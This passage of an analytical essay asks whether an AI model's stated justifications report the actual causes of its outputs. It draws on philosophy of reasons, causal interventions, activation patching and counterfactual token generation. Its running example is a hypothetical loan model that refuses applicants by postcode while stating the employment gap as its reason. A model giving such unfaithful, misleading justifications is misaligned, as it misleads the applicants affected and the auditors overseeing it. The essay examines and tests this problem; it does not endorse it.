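The bank could make the same mistake with more serious results. Suppose its rules require refusal whenever a gap exceeds six months, this applicant's gap is eight months, and the model's recommendations have always matched the rules. These facts imply that the model will recommend refusal. They would still imply it if the model had been refusing people by postcode, and the applicants from those postcodes were exactly the ones in the bank's files with long gaps. An auditor who confirms that the stated reason implies the recommendation therefore hasn't found out whether the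 gap influenced it.

### Ensuring that there was some cause

In 1990 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described what they called program explanation, in which a fact explains an outcome without directly producing it. Suppose a closed glass flask cracks when the water in it boils. Particular molecules struck the glass and broke a bond in it. The water's temperature explains why the flask cracked, though it added no force to that of the molecules. In water that hot, some molecule was almost certain to strike hard enough to break the glass, even if these had missed.

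The name comes from an analogy with computer programs, which ensure that certain things happen while events in the machine's circuits produce them. Program explanation fits Lewis's thesis well, since he allows a speaker to explain an event by saying that its history included something of a certain kind. It also conveys that the flask would have cracked even if the details of the collisions had been different, which a list of the collisions would leave out.

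"Because of the employment gap" could be an explanation of this kind. The network receives information about the gap only through the text of the file, where it may appear in a list of dates, the applicant's covering letter and a note from her previous bank. If the gap made it very likely that one passage or another would shift the output towards "Refuse", then the gap explains the recommendation, even though the processing of one particular passage caused it.

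The equation is a harder case, because arithmetic doesn't act on a network. But suppose most of what people write about numbers is correct. Since 7 × 13 = 91, the textbooks, tables of primes and forum posts that discuss 91 will then mostly treat it as composite, and training on them will make the model likely to output "not prime". If some of those pages had been missing, others would have had the same effect. The equation would then relate to the pages roughly as the temperature relates to the molecules. It would explain why some cause of the correct output was present, without identifying which one.

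The equation makes a correct output likely only if people have written about the number often enough and the model has learned from what they wrote. That is probably true of 91, but it evidently wasn't true of 9677, the prime that GPT-4 called composite in the test by Zhang and colleagues. The model's false factorisation couldn't explain that output at all.

We can ask what would have happened if the water in the flask had been cooler, but it is hard to make sense of asking what would have happened if 7 × 13 had not been 91. The training text, however, could have been different. If most pages had called 91 prime, the model would probably have output "prime", even though 7 × 13 would still have been 91. The output therefore depends on what people wrote, and the equation only helps explain why they wrote it. A page that listed 91 as composite without giving its factors could have contributed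 just as much.

Even if the program explanation succeeds, it gives the user little information. In Lewis's example, someone who says "We have lungs because they keep us alive" conveys that lungs came from some process that produces life-sustaining organs, but not whether that process was evolution or creation. Similarly, "The model output 'not prime' because 7 × 13 = 91" could convey that some process tends to make the model's answers about familiar numbers correct, but not whether the network used the factors. The equation can therefore explain the output, but only to a user who already knows that the training text is mostly right.

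### "Explanatory" and "causal" faithfulness

Machine-learning researchers also use the words "explanatory" and "causal", but for a different distinction. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires that the model's answer depend causally on the reasoning text.

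"Explanatory faithfulness" concerns what philosophers call causal explanation. Researchers often test for it by changing the input and checking whether the justification mentions the changes that affected the answer. The term doesn't cover explanations that cite no cause, though a reader of Schnieder might expect it to. An explanation of why 91 is not prime, for example, can be perfect and still fail to reflect anything the model did. The name "causal faithfulness" is also misleading, because it sounds like a requirement that the text state a cause of the answer, when the requirement it adds is that the text itself be a cause of the answer.

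The phrase "because of the employment gap", printed after "Refuse", has explanatory faithfulness if the gap did lead the model to refuse. It can't have causal faithfulness, since it came after the answer. For causal faithfulness, Siegel and colleagues require at a minimum that the explanation come before the prediction. The justification can still influence later outputs, because it is now part of the context. If the loan officer asks the model to reconsider, its second recommendation may depend on the justification.

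Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring dependence separately from explanatory faithfulness. A capable model may be able to solve a task without written reasoning, so it can be difficult to ensure that its answer relies on the text. The answer can also depend on text that is uninformative, if the model has come to use words differently from human readers. So showing that an answer depends on its chain of thought doesn't establish that the chain of thought, read in the ordinary way, describes how the model reached the answer. A post-hoc justification would lack causal faithfulness even if it were true, so finding that it lacks causal faithfulness gives no reason to think it false.

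## Whether a reason for an act must be its cause

A loan officer who refuses an application "because of the employment gap" gives the applicant her reason for refusing, and a model that outputs the same words appears to do the same. If the reason for an act must be one of its causes, the model's justification is false whenever the gap had no effect on the output. If a reason can be something other than a cause, the justification might state the model's reason correctly regardless of what the network computed. A third possibility is that the model has no reasons.

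### Three things people call a reason

*Reasons for Action*, Maria Alvarez's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent took to favour the act and acted on. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the agent acted. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a government to introduce one. Ministers who introduce it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks have a different motivating reason.

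Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he thinks calls for killing her. But an infidelity that never happened can't explain anything, so the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes it happened. His jealousy also explains the killing, though he doesn't think his jealousy counts in favour of it.

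Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief can supply a motivating reason or only an apparent one. The same dispute would arise if a language model justified its assessment of a job applicant with "because of the employment gap", but the applicant had never been out of work and a clerk had mistyped a date. On either view, only the record of a gap could have influenced the model.

Alvarez argued in *How many kinds of reasons?* (2009) that the different kinds of reasons are roles that facts play, and that one fact can play several. A nurse tells Jess to fast because she is having an operation the next day, and Jess gives a friend the same fact to explain why she is fasting. In other cases, a fact explains what someone did without being their motive. Fred gives to charity because he is generous, but his own generosity is not a consideration he acts on. Similarly, Angie missed a party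 because she forgot about it, and forgetting was not her motive for staying away.

The equation 7 × 13 = 91 is a normative reason to answer that 91 is not prime. It is the model's motivating reason only if the model took it to show that 91 is not prime and answered accordingly. If the network had only an association between "91" and "not prime", that association is an explanatory reason for the answer, and the equation is not a motivating reason.

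In the loan file, the postcode could be an explanatory reason without being a motivating one. It might have led the model to give the employment gap more weight than it would have with a different postcode, much as a bias towards items on the right can make one look better to a shopper. "Because of the employment gap" would then state the motivating reason correctly but omit the postcode's influence, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

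### Davidson's challenge

Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the reason someone acts on is a cause of the act. By a reason he meant a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, together with a belief that this act is of that kind. If a man wants light and flips a switch that he believes will provide it, he turns on the light intentionally. If he also alerts a burglar he doesn't know about, he doesn't do that intentionally, because he had no such attitude or belief about alerting anyone.

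Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, illustrates the argument with Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago. She could meet Carol there, and she could meet Steve. She goes only to meet Carol. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Amelie wants to see Steve, believes that travelling to Chicago would let her, and travels to Chicago. Yet she doesn't travel for that reason.
2. So a person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without acting on the reason.
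3. Seeing Steve would justify the trip as well as seeing Carol would, so justification alone can't tell us which reason she acted on.
4. The difference is that she travels because she wants to see Carol, and this "because" needs an account.
5. Causation provides one, and no other relation seems to.
6. So the reason she acts on is a cause of her trip.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Speaks (2004) writes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main argument for treating reasons as causes is that there is no real alternative. His opponents held that to give a reason is to place the act in a context or pattern that makes sense of it. But a trip to see Steve would make sense too. Davidson thought their accounts left out the idea that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason".

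The loan file might likewise show both the gap and a large overdraft, and either might justify refusal under the bank's rules. If Davidson is right, the gap was the model's reason only if it helped cause the output.

Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons couldn't be causes, because a reason has a logical connection with the act it explains, while a cause and its effect must be distinct events. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events rather than between the events themselves. The description "the pain that the dentist's drilling caused" mentions the drilling, but the drilling and the pain are still two events. His reply answers an objection to the causal view but gives no further support to the fifth step.

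### The climber who lets go

Davidson later described a case in which a person's reason causes the movement it favours, but the person does not act for that reason. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens, but he does not choose to let go.

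Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. A desire and belief are the reason for an act only if they cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. The case doesn't refute his argument about Amelie, because, as Speaks points out, he had claimed only that causation is necessary for acting on a reason. But it weakens his complaint that his opponents couldn't say what "because" adds to justification, since he couldn't say what it adds to causation.

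A model's output could come about in the same way. Suppose the bank's software adds a form headed "Refusals and appeals" to the file of anyone who has been out of work for six months, and the word "Refusals" makes "Refuse" a more probable next token. The employment gap then caused the recommendation. If an engineer deleted the gap from the applicant's records and had the software reassemble the file, the output would change. But the gap affected the output through the form's heading, not through its bearing on whether she would repay. "Because of the employment gap" would therefore be true as a statement of a cause but false as a statement of a reason.

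### Giving a reason without a hypothesis

In the 1930s Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished sharply between reasons and causes. He held that a claim about an act's cause is a hypothesis, which rests on repeated experience of what follows what, but that a person can state her own reason without such experience and without making a hypothesis. A court that asks her why she did it assumes that she knows, though nobody assumes that she knows the laws governing her body and mind.

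Anna's reasons for an act may be its causes even if she knows her reasons with certainty and can only conjecture the causes. Queloz (2017), in *Two Orders of Things*, considers the argument that this difference shows her reasons are not the causes. The argument is fallacious. By the same reasoning, if Anna knows who her father is but can only guess who a masked man is, the masked man cannot be her father, though in fact he may be.

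Queloz thinks Wittgenstein had a better argument. The agent's authority over her reasons comes from how we use the word "reason", not from a good view of her own mind. What she sincerely gives as her reason is what we call her reason, except in special cases such as self-deception. Wittgenstein imagines a man who always guesses correctly what someone else is thinking. The other person's truthful confirmation is what makes his guesses correct. If a person's reasons were processes inside her, we might in principle use an instrument to correct her about them. Wittgenstein thinks anyone who accepts this misunderstands what she is doing when she gives a reason.

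Friedrich Waismann recorded the example of a train driver who stops at a red signal. Asked why, the driver answers, "Because the signal says to stop here." A habit or a reflex may have caused him to stop, but he need not know the cause to give this answer. He cites a rule, which justifies stopping in a way that a reflex doesn't. When a language model writes "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91", its explanation looks much like the driver's answer. It gives the mathematics that makes the output correct but leaves open whether an association produced it.

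But the driver's answer and his habit usually agree, so nobody has to choose between them. Suppose he would have stopped whatever colour the signal was, because he always stops at that spot. "Because the signal says to stop here" would still justify stopping, but it would be odd to say that the signal was his reason. The exception for self-deception implies the same, since something other than his sincere answer must then settle what his reason was. Davidson accepted that people usually know their reasons without evidence, and thought this was compatible with reasons being causes. Speaks objects that Davidson never explained how anyone could know a cause without evidence.

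Even if Wittgenstein is right about people, the authority he describes belongs to speakers whose sincerity others can take for granted. We don't take models' sincerity for granted, and an applicant who suspects that her postcode decided the outcome has no reason to. Queloz also notes that Wittgenstein's arguments address whether reasons are causes, but leave open whether explaining an act by its reasons is a special form of causal explanation.

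### Settling the question of whether to act

In *Reasons for Action*, Hieronymi (2011) looks for a position between Davidson and his opponents. In her example, Erin leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks that a meeting is over. "Why did she leave?" could mean "From her point of view, why leave?", and the answer is that the meeting was over. It could also mean "How did it come about that Erin left?", as one might ask why an engine failed. The end of the meeting can't explain that, because the meeting didn't end.

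Hieronymi thinks Davidson was right to demand an answer to the second question. But it isn't enough to find a belief and a desire that caused Erin's departure and also happen to make it reasonable. The climber had a belief and a desire like that, though treating the danger as a reason to let go played no part in his letting go.

Hieronymi proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on it. Erin faced the question of whether to leave. She took the end of the meeting to settle it, in settling it she came to intend to leave, and she carried out the intention. That complex fact explains her departure, and it includes her reason as what settled the question for her. Hieronymi need not say that the fact caused the departure. On her account, the climber didn't loosen his hold for a reason, because he never settled the question of whether to loosen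 it.

Hieronymi concedes that her account leaves the activity of settling a question unanalysed, and that some readers will see the account as an analysis of acting for a reason rather than an explanation of an act. If Erin was also bored, and boredom could equally have settled the question, the account requires that one of the two reasons settled it but doesn't explain what made it that one. Davidson's challenge to explain this difference therefore still applies.

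A prompt can pose the question "Approve or refuse?", and "Refuse" answers it. On her account, the employment gap is the model's reason for that answer only if the model took the gap to settle the question. A network in which the gap raised the probability of a token may or may not have done this, and we can't tell which from the words "because of the employment gap".

### Other answers to Davidson

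Several philosophers have since tried to say what singles out Amelie's reason without appealing to causes. Carl Ginet appeals to the intention that accompanies the act. On his view, Amelie travels in order to see Carol if, in travelling, she intends to see Carol by doing so, even if the intention doesn't cause the trip. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to the purpose of the act, which they don't think can be reduced to anything causal. Capraru defends the causal view but grants that these answers plausibly meet Davidson's challenge, though Wilson's and Sehon's require purposes that many philosophers don't accept as basic features of the world.

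Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro hold that explaining an act by a reason means making sense of it. As Capraru presents their view, the reason for an act is whichever one makes the most sense of it. He objects that this would make people far more rational than they are. Someone who puts off her work all afternoon doesn't necessarily do so for the best available reason. The view has a worse result for models. If the gap makes the most sense of a refusal, then the gap was the reason for it, even if the network responded only to the postcode. A bank could then justify any recommendation by finding a good argument for it afterwards.

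Megan Fritts proposes testing whether the act depends on the reason. By this test, Amelie travels because she is meeting Carol if she wouldn't be travelling otherwise. Capraru offers a counterexample. He goes to the supermarket because avocados are cheap on Thursdays, and doesn't think about being short of yogurt. If the offer had been cancelled, he would have checked his shopping list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. The cheap avocados were his reason, although he would have gone without the offer.

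Capraru then raises a new challenge for those who deny that reasons cause acts. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their acts from their reasons much better than by chance. This match is easy to understand if reasons cause acts, but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence. He allows that some common cause might produce first the reasons and then the acts, but thinks his opponents have yet to find one.

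This argument puts a burden on Capraru's opponents but doesn't refute them, and he presents it that way. It also supports a weaker claim than Davidson's. Davidson held that the idea of acting for a reason includes the idea of a cause. Capraru defends only the claim that reasons are in fact causes, and that causing the act is what makes something the reason for it. He leaves open whether a person who gives a reason thereby says anything about causes. A justification could therefore make no causal claim even if every reason people act on is a cause.

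### Whether a model has motivating reasons

All of these accounts concern agents who take some things to count in favour of others. One might argue that a model is not such an agent:

1. A justification reports the speaker's motivating reason for an act only if the speaker took the stated consideration to favour the act and was guided by it.
2. A language model takes nothing to favour anything.
3. So no justification that a model generates reports its motivating reason.

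The conclusion follows, and the first premise is close to a definition. But taking something to favour an act can't require a conscious thought or a spoken argument, because then the train driver would rarely have a reason for stopping. The premise also allows a model to report somebody else's reason. If the people who wrote the bank's rules thought that long gaps made default more likely, a model that says "The bank refuses such loans because of the employment gap" could be reporting their motivating reason, whatever the model itself is like.

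The second premise is much less secure. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for internal representation is strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Other studies show that changing such internal states changes a model's outputs.

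A model might likewise represent the applicant as having been out of work for eight months. To take the gap as favouring refusal, it would also need something like an aim that refusal serves, such as keeping the bank from making bad loans. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such aims inconclusive. They cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to propose a more generous split if it had previously played the responder, while the GPT-4 version's proposals stayed the same. Such behaviour suggests planning around another player, but it doesn't show a stable goal. They see striking new evidence in agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with code editors and web browsers, but still regard the question as open.

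Nobody has established that language models never treat one thing as counting in favour of another. But a system that pursues a goal through a hundred steps gives us more evidence on this question than one that prints "Refuse" after reading a file. If rearranging the file's paragraphs changed "Refuse" to "Approve", it would be hard to see any aim behind either word.

#### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have looked for the answer in the system's behaviour rather than inside the network. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He thought that for a system to have beliefs and desires is just for this method to predict its behaviour reliably, and better than simpler methods do. Goldstein and Levinstein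 class him as an interpretationist, along with Davidson, who held both that we ascribe beliefs by interpreting behaviour and that reasons are causes.

The stance can make the second premise false even if we discover nothing about the network. If we credit the loan model with the aim of avoiding bad loans and the belief that long gaps make default more likely, we predict that it will refuse applicants with long gaps, whatever their postcode, and approve similar applicants without them. If it does, we have grounds for saying that it took the gap to count in favour of refusal. If its recommendations follow the postcodes instead, another description predicts them better, and the sentence about the gap is further behaviour to explain.

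For Dennett, then, a model's stated reason has no special authority over the pattern of its recommendations. His approach helps less with a single case. In a file with both a gap and an overdraft, the same beliefs and aims predict "Refuse" on either ground, and the pattern over many files may not show which ground mattered in this one. Davidson's challenge was about this kind of case.

#### Being bound by a reason

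Robert Brandom's philosophy of language suggests a stricter requirement. For Brandom, asserting something means taking on a commitment. The speaker becomes answerable for what follows from the assertion, and others may ask her to defend it or take it back. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things asserts nothing, because it doesn't grasp what "red" implies or rules out. Queloz attributes to Wittgenstein the related idea that a person who states her reason commits herself to its being her reason.

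A loan officer who refuses an application "because of the employment gap" has to reconsider if the gap turns out to be a clerk's error. She also has to explain herself if she approves the next applicant, who has a longer gap and an otherwise identical record. One can object that a model has no such obligations, because its next conversation may begin without any trace of this one. GPT-4, for example, contradicted itself across conversations about whether 13 divides 9677.

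Inconsistency alone doesn't prove the objection, because people break commitments and remain bound by them. Models can also respond to challenges within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to revise her beliefs when given strong evidence, which seems to exclude a network whose weights no longer change. They answer that a model can adapt to new information in its context, so it could revise something like a current belief without changing its weights. A model told that the date was a typing error may well withdraw its recommendation. It is harder to say whether the model is then honouring a commitment or only producing the text that usually follows a correction. It would be one sign of a commitment if the correction also changed how the model treated the next file with the same error.

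The requirement also concerns something slightly different from the second premise. A dog that runs to the door because it hears its owner outside seems to act on a reason, but it can't make a statement that anyone could hold it to. Likewise, a model might have motivating reasons and be unable to give them in Brandom's sense. Conversely, if a bank sends the applicant the model's sentence as its decision, the bank is bound by that justification and has to defend it, whether or not the model has a mind.

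### Three ways to take the loan justification

Suppose an auditor discovers that the postcode alone caused the refusal. On one view, "Refuse, because of the employment gap" was a causal claim and the auditor has shown it to be false, so the bank should withdraw it and tell the applicant about the postcode. Even if the auditor had found that the gap affected the output, it might not have done so in the right way to be the model's reason.

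On another view, the sentence defended the answer and made no claim about its causes, so the auditor's discovery does not refute it. To refute it, the applicant would have to show that the bank's rules allow such gaps, or that her gap is weak evidence of whether she will repay. Freitag's reason-giving use of "because" also fits this view, if the model has the beliefs that such a use expresses. A bank may legitimately offer such a defence, but it can't also present it as a record of how the recommendation came about. If the postcode caused the refusal, the applicant has a complaint that defending the result does not address.

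On the remaining view, the model asserted nothing and only produced text in the form of a reason, so it had no claim to withdraw and no reason of its own to misstate. This would follow if models can't make commitments, but the words would still have meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of what a model's text means from whether the model has a psychology, and some philosophers compare models to libraries. A loan officer can understand the sentence and copy it into a letter. Once she signs the letter, she is asserting that the gap was the reason, and she may be wrong.

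The applicant can therefore ask whether the gap caused the output without first finding out whether the model has a mind, just as a mechanic can find out why an engine failed even though engines don't act for reasons.

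## What it takes for something to be a cause of a model's output

A mechanic who suspects a spark plug can replace it, change nothing else and try the ignition again. If the engine starts, the old plug was a cause of the failure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed this procedure into theories of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares. Both theories rely on interventions. An intervention sets one factor to a new value while leaving the rest of the system's workings alone. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, or change how probable it is.

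### Changing one factor and nothing else

Pearl works with structural causal models. As Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard explain in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, such a model has an equation for each factor, which computes its value from other factors and from outside influences treated as given. Intervening on a factor means replacing its equation with a fixed value and keeping all the other equations.

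An intervention therefore differs from a comparison of past cases. If the bank's model refuses people by postcode, and employment gaps are more common in the postcodes it refuses, the bank's records will show more refusals among applicants with gaps even if the model ignores gaps. An auditor can intervene by changing the employment dates in a single file to close the gap, keeping the postcode the same and running the model again. If the model ignores gaps, the probability of refusal will not change.

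The effect of a factor is the change in the output's probability when that factor alone changes. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention:

effect of the gap = P(Refuse | do(gap)) − P(Refuse | do(no gap))

The rest of the file is the same in both cases. "No gap" has to mean a specific replacement, such as dates that join up, and "no postcode" might mean a postcode from another part of the city. A different replacement could give a different effect.

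### The loan file in numbers

Imagine that the auditor edits the applicant's file and reads off these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

| File | Probability of "Refuse" |
|---|---|
| Full file | 0.90 |
| Without the employment gap | 0.88 |
| Without the postcode | 0.40 |
| Without both | 0.35 |

The gap has an effect of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, and the postcode has an effect of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If the auditor removes the postcode first, the gap's effect is slightly larger, at 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. The model may still be treating the gap the same way in both files, because a probability of 0.88 has little room to rise, and the gap raises the odds of refusal by just under a quarter in both cases. The size of a factor's effect on the probability therefore depends on what else is in the file.

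As a claim about the output's cause, "Refuse, because of the employment gap" is true here if any rise in probability is enough. But this standard is very low. The network computes with every token in its context, so almost any edit might shift the probability a little, and "because of the applicant's middle name" could also count as true. Most people would take the sentence to name the factor that mattered most, but the postcode's effect was 25 times as large as the gap's. Moving house would lower the applicant's chance of another refusal from 90% to 40%, while a year of steady work would lower it only to 88%.

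At a temperature of zero, the sentence doesn't meet even the low standard, because the program always picks the more probable token. The model outputs "Refuse" with or without the gap, and "Approve" whenever the postcode is missing. The gap still raises a probability inside the computation, but the output doesn't depend on the gap.

### When either factor is enough

Now suppose the probability of refusal is 0.90 on the full file, 0.90 with only the gap or only the postcode removed, and 0.10 with both removed. Removing either factor alone has no effect, so neither is a cause under the simple counterfactual test, which counts a factor as a cause only if the output would have been different without it. Yet the two together raise the probability of refusal by 0.80, so the test gives the wrong result here.

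An outcome is overdetermined when each of two factors is enough to produce it. In the usual philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it.

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event, to deal with such cases. On their definition, a factor can be a cause even if the outcome doesn't depend on it as things actually stand, provided the outcome would depend on it if some other factor were changed. They wrote the definition for systems without chance, though philosophers have since extended it to probabilities. The loan model involves no chance at a temperature of zero. It outputs "Approve" if both factors are absent and "Refuse" otherwise. If the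 postcode is absent, the model outputs "Refuse" with the gap and "Approve" without it, so the gap is a cause. The same reasoning with the gap absent makes the postcode a cause. Both factors therefore count as causes under this definition, although neither did under the simple test.

The definition has to exclude some contingencies, or too many things would count as causes. Suppose fire A burns a house down, and fire B would have done so otherwise. The burning depends on fire B under the contingency that nobody lit fire A. Halpern and Pearl don't want to count fire B as a cause, so they allow only contingencies that don't alter the active causal processes.

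Stating that restriction exactly has proved difficult. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. The postcode was in the file, so we can no longer suppose it was absent when testing whether the gap was a cause. On this version, the gap and the postcode together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense, and he proves that any such part counts as a cause on the earlier versions. He also says he knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right. For the loan file, the choice of definition matters little because every version gives both factors a role.

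These definitions determine whether something is a cause but don't measure how much it mattered. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a measure called degree of responsibility, which Halpern developed with Hana Chockler. A factor's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed before the factor makes the difference. In the overdetermined file, the gap makes the difference only after the postcode is removed, so the gap's responsibility is 1/2, as is the postcode's. With the first set of numbers and a temperature of zero, the postcode's responsibility is 1 and the gap's is 0.

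Harding and colleagues treat a because-sentence as true if and only if it names an actual cause. On their view, "because of the employment gap" is true of the overdetermined file. But they also measure how good an explanation is by how much it helps the listener get what she wants, and by that measure this one is poor. If the applicant closes the gap but keeps her address, her chance of refusal is still 90%, so she needs to hear about both factors.

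The same four probabilities could also arise if the network uses the postcode only when there is no gap. On the full file, the gap then produces the output and the postcode plays no part, like a second rock that arrives after the bottle has shattered. Philosophers call this preemption. Halpern's modified definition gives the right answer if we add a variable for whether the network used the postcode. On the full file, the network didn't use it. If we hold that fixed and remove the gap, the model outputs "Approve", so the gap alone is the cause. An auditor who has only the four probabilities can't tell whether "because of the employment gap" names one of two causes or the only one.

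### Redundant causes inside a network

An auditor with access to the network could look inside it, but the same difficulties arise there, as Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Researchers who study the insides of networks mostly rely on interventions. In activation patching, for example, they run a model on "The managers" and record one component's output. They then run the model on "The manager", but replace that component's output with the recorded one. If the model shifts from "is" towards "are" as the next word, the component affects the choice of verb.

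Testing one component at a time can miss causes. Mueller imagines a component that predicts the names of countries and receives input from a detector of geographical terms and a detector of political terms. If either input is enough to bring the predictor close to its maximum, removing only one barely affects it, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Testing one at a time can also miss a component that another preempts. Researchers have found "backup" components that take over when the component that normally does a job is disabled. Researchers can find the main component by disabling it, but they discover its backup only if they keep the main component disabled and test again.

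Measuring the size of each component's effect, rather than only whether it has one, can still miss causes. Even if a partial cause shows up as a small effect, Mueller argues that researchers usually set a threshold and discard effects below it, so each component is again counted as either a cause or not. Measuring size also doesn't help with a pair of components whose separate effects are close to zero.

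It isn't clear how often this happens. Preemption is better documented than simultaneous overdetermination, which Mueller grants nobody had yet demonstrated in a large language model. Mueller also grants that components which promote the same output usually add to one another, so a test can detect each one's effect. But networks do contain a lot of redundancy, since engineers can often remove parts of them with little loss of performance.

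Mueller recommends testing combinations of components where possible, and adding a factor where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. In the overdetermined loan file, removing either factor alone made no difference. But adding the gap alone to the version with neither factor raises the probability of refusal from 0.10 to 0.90, and adding the postcode alone has the same effect, so either factor is enough to make refusal likely.

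Mueller's other problem concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, suppose that in a loan decision a gap makes the network give more weight to the covering letter, the letter explains the gap well, and the model outputs "Approve". Given the gap, the model would have refused without the extra weight on the letter, but it would have approved anyway if there had been no gap. A justification could correctly describe how the gap influenced the way the network processed the letter, although the approval didn't depend on the gap.

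Such steps can still be worth knowing. Earlier researchers had found a component in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps it continue "1, 2, 3" with "4". They had kept only components with a measurable effect on the final output, so it was unclear how the input activated this one. Mueller traced the causes of the component's activity. They included detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for number sequences, which fed detectors for increasing sequences.

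Despite these problems, Mueller doesn't reject counterfactual tests. Rival theories of causation often attract people who can't run the experiment, as in much of medicine, but anyone with access to a network can change any part of it and run it again.

### Explaining a random refusal

With the first set of numbers, the model outputs "Approve" for the full file one time in ten. The gap and the postcode help to explain why "Refuse" had a probability of 0.90. But if the model output "Refuse" on this occasion, they don't seem to explain why it did so rather than output "Approve", because they would have been present either way. Lewis thought that, in general, we can explain a chance event but not why it happened rather than the alternative.

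The applicant may want to know, more specifically, whether this refusal would have been an approval without the gap. Rerunning the model on the edited file doesn't obviously answer that question, because the rerun uses a new random draw. If the output is "Approve", the cause may be removing the gap or the new draw.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe the difference using Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns which things occur together, intervention concerns what happens when one changes something, and counterfactual reasoning concerns what would have happened on a particular past occasion if something had been different. Effect sizes belong to the level of intervention, while the applicant's question is counterfactual.

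### Holding the noise fixed

To answer such questions, *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) models the sampler, the part of the program that picks each token using the network's probabilities and a set of random numbers, called the noise. If the computer can reproduce the noise, one can edit the text, apply the same noise and see which token the sampler picks.

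Their sampler gives each token t a score by adding a noise value U to the logarithm of the token's probability D, and picks the token with the highest score:

T = argmax over t of (log D(t) + U(t))

The noise values come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the model chooses each token with exactly the probability assigned to it. Suppose the noise on this occasion was 0.2 for "Refuse" and 1.5 for "Approve". On the full file, "Refuse" scores log 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.09 and "Approve" scores log 0.10 + 1.5 = −0.80, so the model refuses. Without the gap, the scores are 0.07 and −0.62, and it still refuses. Without the postcode, they are −0.72 and 0.99, and it approves, so this refusal depended on the postcode and not on the gap.

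Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new noise, it writes something unrelated. With the original noise, it writes "It is the color of lavender." They also had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra and then changed her name to Maeve. The two stories began in the same way, but Lyra lost everything in the end, while Maeve got her lost love back. Since the noise was the same, the name must have made the difference, which supports the suspicion that almost any edit can have some effect.

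They also used the method to look for bias. The same model invented 114 people with attributes such as sex, occupation and income. The median income was the same for men and women, so comparing medians would not have revealed a bias. But when the researchers changed a man into a woman and kept the noise fixed, the income usually stayed the same or fell, and when they changed a woman into a man, it usually stayed the same or rose.

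Ravfogel and colleagues use the same formula for text whose noise nobody recorded. They draw noise values at random from those that would have produced the observed text, then change the network rather than the prompt. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome, and worked out what it would then have written in place of 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. About 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome. Other details also changed, and in one sentence the Louvre's founder went from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

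Both groups acknowledge that a model's probabilities don't determine these counterfactuals. Two samplers can give every token the same probability on every prompt, so that nobody could tell them apart by counting outputs, and still differ in what they would have output if the prompt had been different. Suppose a sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and lists "Refuse" first, so that it refuses whenever the number is below the probability of refusal. Of its refusals on the full file, 44% would still have been refusals without the postcode, with the same number drawn (0.40 ÷ 0.90). Another sampler works the same way but always lists the more probable token first. Without the postcode, it approves when the number is below 0.60 and refuses when it is above, so only 33% of its refusals would still have been refusals (0.30 ÷ 0.90).

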